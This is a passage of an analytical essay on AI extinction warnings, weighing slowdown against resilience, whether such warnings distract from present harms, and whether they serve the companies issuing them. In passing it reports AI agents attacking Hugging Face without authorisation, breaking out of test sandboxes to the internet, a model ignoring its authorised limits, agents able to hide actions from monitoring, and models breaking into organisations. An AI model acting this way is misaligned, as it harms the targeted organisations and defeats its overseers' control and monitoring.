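Jecker and colleagues cite a formula from hazard analysis that helps to compare the main policies on offer:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Amodei's plan to slow the growth of capabilities would mainly reduce the hazard. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment research, the danger could be greatly reduced. Resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, reduces vulnerability. Examples include backup systems for hospitals and faster repair of software flaws. Since the factors multiply, halving both hazard and vulnerability would cut the risk to a quarter.

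Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their enormous effects. Narayanan said in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects the changes to take decades because so much has to go right before a new ability becomes useful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They regard alignment as one of several defences.

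Slow adoption protects people from products they have not yet started using, but it did not protect Hugging Face from agents running inside OpenAI's own tests. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses Narayanan's idea that the outside world also limits how fast developers can improve AI. An agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from failures with real customers, who may not want to be test subjects. This limit is probably weakest for skills that agents can practise entirely on computers, such as hacking and AI research, the skills that worry Amodei most. Hugging Face's quick recovery, though, counts in favour of resilience.

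Both sides can use the evidence on adoption. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Stanford report which found that 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business last year, but that the use of agents was below 10% in almost every part. The newspaper's commentator concludes that a slowdown would do most businesses little harm, since they have yet to exploit the AI they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the same figures to argue that a slowdown is unnecessary.

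If Amodei is wrong and the danger is slight, the main harm from slowing down will be delayed benefits. He expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Suppose these cures would save 2 million lives a year and slowing down delays them by a year. The delay is worth 2 million lives only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would have to believe that slowing down removes a quarter of it, but if the risk is 10%, slowing down would need to remove only 1/400 of it. Democracies could also lose their lead if they slowed down and other countries did not, though Amodei believes that coordination could prevent this.

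If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong and the danger comes quickly, resilience may not be ready. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, but building resilience requires both to change. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may take as long to prepare for an attack by it. And if the loss of control were permanent, recovery would be impossible. If the danger never comes, resilience wastes much less, because better security also stops ordinary criminals.

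Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the existential risk is negligible. The reader who answered them added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Resilience clearly meets the first condition, and a general slowdown is clearly meant to meet the second. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company has a good chance of meeting both. The evaluators might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests months earlier, and their work would not need to delay any cures.

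## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

A ranking of harms implies where a government should direct its attention. Critics such as Gebru say that extinction warnings have already drawn that attention away from people AI is hurting now. If they are right, even a sincere warning about a real danger can do damage.

### The argument and its holders

Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from the pressing issues of the day. This complaint spread in the summer of 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. In June the editors of Nature criticised the "doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, agreed that month, calling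 such fears "distractions", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune.

The fullest version came from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay that Noema magazine published in July 2023. One of its four authors is a vice president at Google. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Extinction warnings take a share of them.
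3. That share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Governments therefore deal with present harms less well than they would have done.

In support of the first premise, Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only a limited number of laws each year, that academics cannot study every risk, and that people copy one another in deciding what to pay attention to. The same year, a law professor wrote in Flux that "money and attention are finite", in reply to those who want to deal with everything at once. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", because people whom AI harms today would have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

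In September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Gebru had made a similar case in The Nation's podcast *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024). In her 2026 interview with CNN, according to Fakti, she added that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security also pushes discrimination and opaque decisions into the background, and can take decisions about AI out of public debate. Bender argues in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) that companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction.

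These critics seldom specify whether they mean the attention of the public, journalists, legislators, or researchers and their funders. The argument could be true of some of these groups and not others, and testing it requires different evidence for each.

### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite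 real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk on these ratings.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
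|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (scale of 1 to 5) | – | +0.25 (1 to 5); +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1 to 5) | – | +0.12 (1 to 5); +0.14 (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

Testing many claims at once will produce some effects by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also report adjusted results. After the adjustment, only three effects were statistically significant, all increases: the two on the five-point scale for existential harm, and the rise of 0.18 for immediate harm in the first experiment. Reading about extinction therefore made people somewhat more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms.

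The figure of −0.42 is the exception. People in the second experiment who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the critics would predict. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. It is probably a chance result, but the paper's title is still stronger than its findings support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was similarly careful in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

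In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. A smaller experiment, a 2023 survey of students by a researcher named Friedrich, also counts against the critics. Students who had been made to think about AI safety were more supportive of solving AI ethics problems, according to a summary by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

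These experiments measure what individuals think shortly after reading a few headlines, so they do not show what happens after years of such headlines, or what parliaments do. They also do not test the critics' claim that stories about extinction replace stories about present harms, such as faked nude pictures, because the control group read no headlines. The results are good evidence that extinction stories do not make people care less about present harms, but they do not show what people would have learned about if editors had run other stories.

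### What newspapers cover

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes both open letters of 2023. They used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks received the most coverage, at about 51%, while existential risks ranked fifth, at about 7%.

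Even if every mention of existential risk had displaced a mention of some other harm, removing the extinction stories would have raised coverage of other harms from about 93% of the total to 100%, an increase of roughly one-thirteenth. That is the upper limit on the distraction. It would be a real loss, but far too small to explain why any present harm goes unregulated.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers six countries over the same period. Misinformation appeared in about 21% of articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets. Coverage otherwise differed by politics, with right-leaning outlets writing most about malicious uses of AI and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects. What readers learn about present harms may therefore depend more on which outlet they choose than on how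 much it writes about extinction.

Both studies draw on the same news database, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In the larger study, the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, and they gave a brief mention the same weight as a front-page investigation. The data also end almost two years before Coxon's resignation. Lennard was reacting to the coverage in September 2026, and extinction almost certainly took up more than 7% of that. The evidence contradicts the claim that doomsday stories crowded out everything else from 2022 to 2024, but it can't rule out that they did so for a few weeks in 2026.

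### Research and its funding

If AI safety were drawing researchers away from AI ethics, their publications should show signs of it. Roytburg and Miller examined conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. The fields are almost the same size by this measure, although more people have written only on safety (9,634) than only on ethics (7,264). These totals do not rule out a loss to ethics, which might have grown faster if safety had not existed. Conference papers also omit much of the work that AI companies do internally.

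Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites Grunewald, who checked at the end of 2023 whether the extinction warnings of spring 2023 had reduced support for organisations that work on present harms. The grants Grunewald found suggested that they had not. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 under a 2021 grant to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms.

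The foundations may have planned these grants before the letters appeared, and the success of ChatGPT made every AI-related subject easier to fund. The figures are also old and a poor guide to what funders have done since. But they are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings quickly took money from groups like Gebru's, because some of the best-known of these groups received larger grants a few months after that spring's warnings.

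### Lawmakers' time

The first premise is most plausible for legislatures, which have a fixed number of days to debate and vote. The second also holds. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial in Nature, points out that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament before November 2023.

The clearest case is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park that month. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers of extinction or catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle misinformation and bias, but leaving those problems to them is reasonable only if they act on them.

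Grunewald found less sign of distraction in Washington. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill takes a legislature almost no time, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For years before 2023, Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law, so extinction warnings cannot be the original reason Americans lack one.

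More recent events fit Gebru's second complaint better than her first. Fakti reports that in November 2026 American senators warned that AI was developing too fast for the state and businesses to protect banks, hospitals, energy systems and government networks. Their warning was about security rather than extinction or discrimination.

Two other versions of the argument do not require attention to be scarce. Richards and colleagues worry that legislators focused on extinction will write the wrong rules. Restricting the release of open models makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies dominate the market. This is the most useful form of the complaint because people can check it law by law. Richards and colleagues accept that some rules serve both purposes, such as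 keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

The editors of Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful machine allows a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the conversation about AI. A parliament could spend twice as many hours on AI and still never hear from someone denied a loan by a faulty system. The experiments on public concern do not test this objection.

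Even where warnings of extinction take up legislators' time, it does not follow that present harms are less well governed, because attention does not always lead to action. Sometimes it does, as when X restricted Grok's ability to undress people in photographs within weeks of an international outcry. Extinction warnings had by then been prominent for nearly three years.

### Whether attention to AI is a fixed amount

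The third premise, that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, is the weakest. Häggström explains why by considering two neighbouring fields within a larger subject, such as AI safety and AI ethics. If the larger subject receives a fixed amount of attention, one field can gain only what the other loses. But interest in one field may draw people to the whole subject, and some of them will then take an interest in the other field.

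Suppose newspapers run 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms, and the extinction articles then increase to 30. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall from 90 to 70. If the total rises to 130, they rise to 100, though their share falls from 90% to 77%. In the second case, a critic who looks at shares and a defender who counts articles could both be right. The number of articles on present harms falls only if the total grows by less than the number of extinction articles does.

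Grunewald's data on Google searches fit the second case slightly better. Most estimated effects were close to zero, but greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fewer for copyright. Several prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023. The search estimates control for general interest in AI but assume that nothing else affected interest in both subjects, which Grunewald admits is probably untrue. Häggström considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks it shows only that critics have been too certain.

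Some of the critics' own remarks fit the view that total attention to AI's risks is growing. Richards and colleagues concede that discussing rogue AI could usefully draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they fear it may backfire. Lennard notes that opposition to data centres and support for banning AI in classrooms were growing across party lines just as the executives issued their warnings. She finds the timing suspicious, but the growing opposition also means that years of talk about extinction had not stopped people from organising against harms they could see.

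The lists of present and future dangers have also begun to overlap. Lennard's present harms include "AI war machines", Richards and colleagues would sound the alarm if governments built autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, and Amodei fears swarms of such weapons. After July 2026, AI agents that break into other people's computers belong on a list of present harms as well. A hearing on any of these subjects would therefore address present harms, not only speculative ones. But the overlap does little to help a woman whose face appears in a faked nude picture, or someone rejected for a job by an algorithm.

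Defenders of the warnings can also argue that self-improving AI would make present harms worse. Systems that identify anonymous writers or change people's minds would improve faster, and regulators would have less time to respond to each new version, so slowing AI development would also protect privacy. This argument is only as sound as the forecast, and it does not apply to harms that require no further progress. A small model from 2025 is already good enough to sort a city's messages. The same reasoning could also justify putting off action on present harms indefinitely, as critics fear.

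### Whether the complaint runs the other way

Häggström, a mathematician who says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He had expected each field to accuse the other of taking its attention. Safety researchers seldom objected to ethicists' work, but they did object to being told to stop talking about extinction. The closest he found to such calls from the safety side were an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and Hinton calling the replacement of humans by AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton added that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of cutting that addition when they quoted Hinton.

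Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support him, since they too found that ethics papers were more likely to attack the other field. But people whose warnings already reach presidents have little need to ask others to be quiet. They can neglect a subject by leaving it out, as Amodei did with privacy and misinformation in the opening list of his September essay. Roytburg and Miller suggest that when safety researchers do criticise ethics, they mostly object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model, which is a complaint about usefulness rather than attention.

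Allaham and colleagues studied news coverage in 27 countries from 2022 to 2024 and found that societal risks received about seven times as much coverage as existential ones. By that measure, safety researchers would have had more reason to complain about a lack of attention than critics concerned with present harms.

Häggström wants the two fields to unite against a third group, which he calls accelerationists. This group includes LeCun and Andreessen, and it mainly fears that regulation will delay AI's benefits. Torres argues instead that safety researchers and accelerationists share intellectual roots and will race towards superintelligence together once they believe alignment is solved. Häggström rejects this but admits some evidence for it, because the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings and race ahead anyway. He also advises his own side to talk less about future generations.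 He thinks telling people that they and their families could die within years is more direct and less likely to make the matter seem remote.

He thinks it is even more important to ask whether the risk is real. If Whittaker is right to call it a "ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the time and money elsewhere. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would not call a warning a distraction even if it took some airtime from privacy campaigners, but someone who puts it at one in a million might, even if it took none.

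## Whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them

Critics who think the danger of extinction is imaginary usually explain company leaders' repeated warnings about it by saying that the warnings benefit the companies. They say the warnings advertise how powerful the product is, lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, and shift the blame for harm from managers to machines. A company could benefit in all these ways even if its leader believed every warning, so proving that it benefits would not prove that its leader is lying.

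### Warnings as advertising

Gebru has been the most persistent in arguing that the warnings are a sales pitch. On 5 November 2026 she told the podcaster Gil Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were "amping up this rhetoric", and she linked it to their plans to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she interprets the message as a claim that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* likewise argues that awe attracts funding. Bender's complaint in September about whom journalists treat as experts fits this charge, because reporters who treat a company's staff as the authorities on its product give the company free publicity. Prospect notes that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up proclaiming the technology's power.

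If the warnings are advertising, we would expect them to be loudest when investors are listening, to do the companies little harm, and to come mainly from people with something to sell. If they aren't, we would expect companies to keep warning even when it hurts business, and people who gain nothing from the warnings to say similar things.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. It lists catastrophic or existential threats from the company's own models among the risks, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. If the warnings were advertising, a document written for investors would be expected to emphasize the danger.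 But the mention of these risks is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

The prospectus also treats the company's reputation for caution as a business risk, warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This was a realistic concern after the dispute with the Pentagon.

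The warnings did not put investors off. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November. Its shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, on a day when Amodei again spoke of "very real risks". But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion. Growth like that would attract investors with or without the warnings.

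Gebru's version of the charge is also hard to test. In the same interview she said that executives were now using the rhetoric as "an excuse not to IPO". If selling shares shows that the warnings were marketing, and postponing the sale shows that they were an excuse, neither outcome can count against her charge. She also recalled Musk telling her in 2015 that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human being. Altman gave his warning the same year. Neither man had a chatbot to sell then, which suggests that they held the belief before they had the product, however they have used that belief since.

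### What the companies have given up

Stopping work costs a company more than advertising does, so the companies' pauses are better evidence than their statements that they believe their own warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed at least four pauses since July.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
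| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security |
| Anthropic, date not given | The first stage of training a new base model | Over a month | To protect its models from theft |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a finished product costs a company more than delaying an unfinished one, though selling an AI agent that ignores its limits would also have been expensive.

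OpenAI did real security work during its September pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

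Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. The company told investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). But pausing to guard its models against theft also protects its most valuable property, and Anthropic might have done so even if nobody there feared extinction.

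These pauses show that the companies have acted on their warnings, but not that either would give up its place in the race, and other evidence suggests Anthropic might not. In February 2026, it removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. In September, Amodei wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

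The company has also made a long pause very expensive. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outside shareholders cannot force him to break that promise, because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes. A fair test, which Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, is whether the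 people who can stop a release still do so after the company misses a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a public company.

### Rules that keep rivals out

LeCun told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter most of the information people receive. Zuckerberg's August manifesto expressed the same fear. In September, Hooker also objected to concentrated power, telling NDTV that a few large companies were deciding "who gets to dictate who slows down" and expecting everyone else to accept it. Goodman reported that Gebru called the leaders' campaign "a ploy for regulatory capture" on 1 October.

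LeCun and Hooker worry that regulation will be too heavy for newcomers and developers of open models, while Gebru expects it to be too light on the companies that helped to write it. A single law could be both, for example if it required expensive paperwork that had little effect on what a large company releases.

If the companies are using their warnings to shape regulation in their own favour, we would expect them to favour rules that only large firms can afford to follow, resist rules that would stop their own products, and ask for exemptions from competition law. If they are not, we would expect them to accept rules that bind them but spare smaller firms, and sometimes to lose money as a result.

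OpenAI and Anthropic are spending more on lobbying, but the increase proves little about their motives by itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter they declared $3.64 million, of which Anthropic accounted for $2.11 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that spending rose as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. A company in that position would hire lobbyists whether it wanted good rules or ones that suited it.

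The companies' requests are more informative. OpenAI lobbied last quarter on subjects including legal protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Amodei's plan also needs the government's help, because an agreement among rivals to limit their progress could break competition law. Such an agreement might be the only way to slow a race that no company wants to leave on its own. It could also protect the companies that are already ahead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hooker's question about who decides is therefore fair, even if Amodei's reasons are good.

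Anthropic's record on particular bills is mixed. In July 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and a month later it wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill that year. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53, but "opposed" is too simple a description of its position on SB 1047.

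Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill that would let regulators block a model's release. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks the draft for setting the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, which it calls permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, since a threshold for banning a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal. But Anthropic did propose the standard regulators would use to judge it.

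The companies have also spent money against each other. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, according to a *New York Post* report, Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). Groups linked to Anthropic supported Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, which he lost after attacks from Leading the Future, a fund linked to OpenAI. The two companies are therefore very unlikely to be working together for the same rules, though each could still be spending money to get rules that suit it. In the same report, the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

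The charge of regulatory capture has better support than the charge that the warnings are advertising, partly because it can be true even if everyone is sincere. Someone who honestly believes his company is the most careful will tend to think good rules look like what it already does.

### Moving the blame to the machine

Gebru has argued for years that talk of independent, superintelligent machines lets the people who build them avoid responsibility. In *Warnings Ignored*, shewritesai quotes her as saying, "We are asking the machine to be ethical." The Contrarian calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink", borrowing Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that passes responsibility along until nobody has it. On 28 September, the computer scientist Talia Ringer likewise wrote in Truthout about companies that "launder responsibility" for tools they created.

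If the warnings help companies shift blame for accidents onto their AI systems, companies will probably say that the AI caused an accident, and courts and regulators will probably hold managers less responsible as a result. If the warnings don't shift blame, they will probably be used as evidence against the people who gave them.

Critics can cite OpenAI's language after July in support of their view. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. That wording blames the agents, although OpenAI itself had switched off the filters and restarted the tests. Anthropic blamed an outside testing partner for its own breaches, but companies have long blamed contractors, and doing so doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

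So far, the strategy is failing with lawyers and officials. A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran. The word "knowingly" matters because a company that has publicly warned that its product could be catastrophic will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy policies. No court has yet decided whether the warnings increase a company's liability. The warnings might still soften public anger by making an accident seem beyond anyone's control, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

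### Warnings from people with less to gain

Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before its share sale and denied that talk of extinction was a "marketing stunt". Three days after Coxon, Joe Benton, who had worked on one of the company's safety teams, published his own reasons for leaving. He wrote that he wanted "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity "may not survive this transition", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. All three gave up jobs at the companies that critics say benefit from such warnings, and an employee who accuses his firm of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to be trying to promote it.

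A resignation is good evidence that someone believes his own warning, but weaker evidence that the warning is right. Coxon and Benton learned about the danger among colleagues who already feared it, and the thousands of employees who are not worried have no reason to announce that they are staying. But the academics Bengio and Russell have given similar warnings, and many researchers in the AI Impacts survey also took the danger seriously. Marketing by a few companies cannot easily explain all of this concern, though years of publicity may have influenced some of the survey answers.

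### Interests on the other side

People who play down the danger also have a financial interest. Huang was head of Nvidia when he dismissed it, though he has since resigned, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. A slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. The company's federal lobbying spending grew from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and had already passed that sum by September 2026. Nvidia also joined AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, so it profits when Anthropic grows, even though the two companies' leaders have disagreed about extinction.

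*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Meta releases open-weight models, which strict controls would affect most, and LeCun was its chief AI scientist for years. Hooker co-founded a young AI company that would find it harder than Google to pay for mandatory testing.

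The campaigners have interests too. Gebru has a new book, *Deep Unlearning*, and runs an institute that depends on grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has taken millions of dollars from Silicon Valley donors, as The Contrarian points out, and its leaders wrote a bestseller about extinction. These sums are tiny beside Anthropic's, but conviction can distort judgement too. Aaron Scher of the institute told TVW that researchers in the AI Impacts survey typically saw "something like a 10% chance" of AI killing everyone, though the usual median was 5%. Scher probably chose the higher figure out of conviction, but that misleads listeners as much as choosing it for money would.

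### What a motive can and cannot show

A fire extinguisher salesman is right when he says that houses burn down. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Still, people have good reason to trust the salesman less than a fire inspector, and they can calculate how much less with simple arithmetic.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. An independent expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. If she warns you, the chance becomes:

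(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the warning comes from someone who profits from it and would give it 80% of the time even if the danger were slight:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 11%

The second warning barely changes your estimate, and it gives you no reason to go below the 10% you started with. People who discover that Amodei profits from his warnings should therefore return to the other evidence rather than conclude that the danger is unreal. Likewise, if Huang would have dismissed the danger whether or not it existed, his dismissal is almost no evidence either way.

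Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a claim on trust. Three independent investigators read the records of the July attack, so the main facts do not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer is harder to check, because much of the evidence is inside companies that benefit when investors believe the claim. His proposal to admit evaluators would help if they can publish what they find without the company's permission.

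### Building what one fears

Critics who want stronger limits accept the warnings and ask why the people who give them keep building AI. Zeteo calls it "capitalist nihilism" for someone like Hubinger to think AI may well kill everyone and continue to develop it. Hooker, who does not believe in the danger, finds the position just as odd. She told NDTV that nobody can say things must stop and also claim to be "the only one who gets to keep going".

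Amodei argues in defence that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has looked for a middle way, a "race to the top" in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others copy its safety practices. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Lansing quotes, describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier.

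Anthropic's bet makes sense only if powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, the company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and its presence doesn't speed up the race so much that the extra danger outweighs the extra care.

The first claim is plausible for any single company, since OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would carry on if it stopped. But when they all reason this way, they all continue, and so create the race that each treats as inevitable. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race": if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

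Some evidence supports the second assumption. Anthropic accepted losing government business over surveillance, and it promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But it also let its models break into three organisations, and its head of alignment science says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes no one can yet build such a system safely. If that is right, being more careful than competitors does little good.

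The defence is weakest on the third point. OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators within days, so the race to the top does sometimes work. But in February Anthropic followed its competitors' example and weakened its own pledge, because they might overtake it. The company has since raised more money in a share sale than any other company, and will probably spend much of it on building more capable models sooner.

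Amodei can answer, probably correctly, that a company outside the frontier would have had no influence over OpenAI in September and that few people would have read his essay. But this justifies building frontier AI only while Anthropic is using its influence to slow the race, and only if there is a point at which the company would stop even if nobody else did. Its original pledge to pause set such a point. Since February, Anthropic has asked the public to trust its leaders to recognise that point when they reach it.

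## What laws and company rules put first

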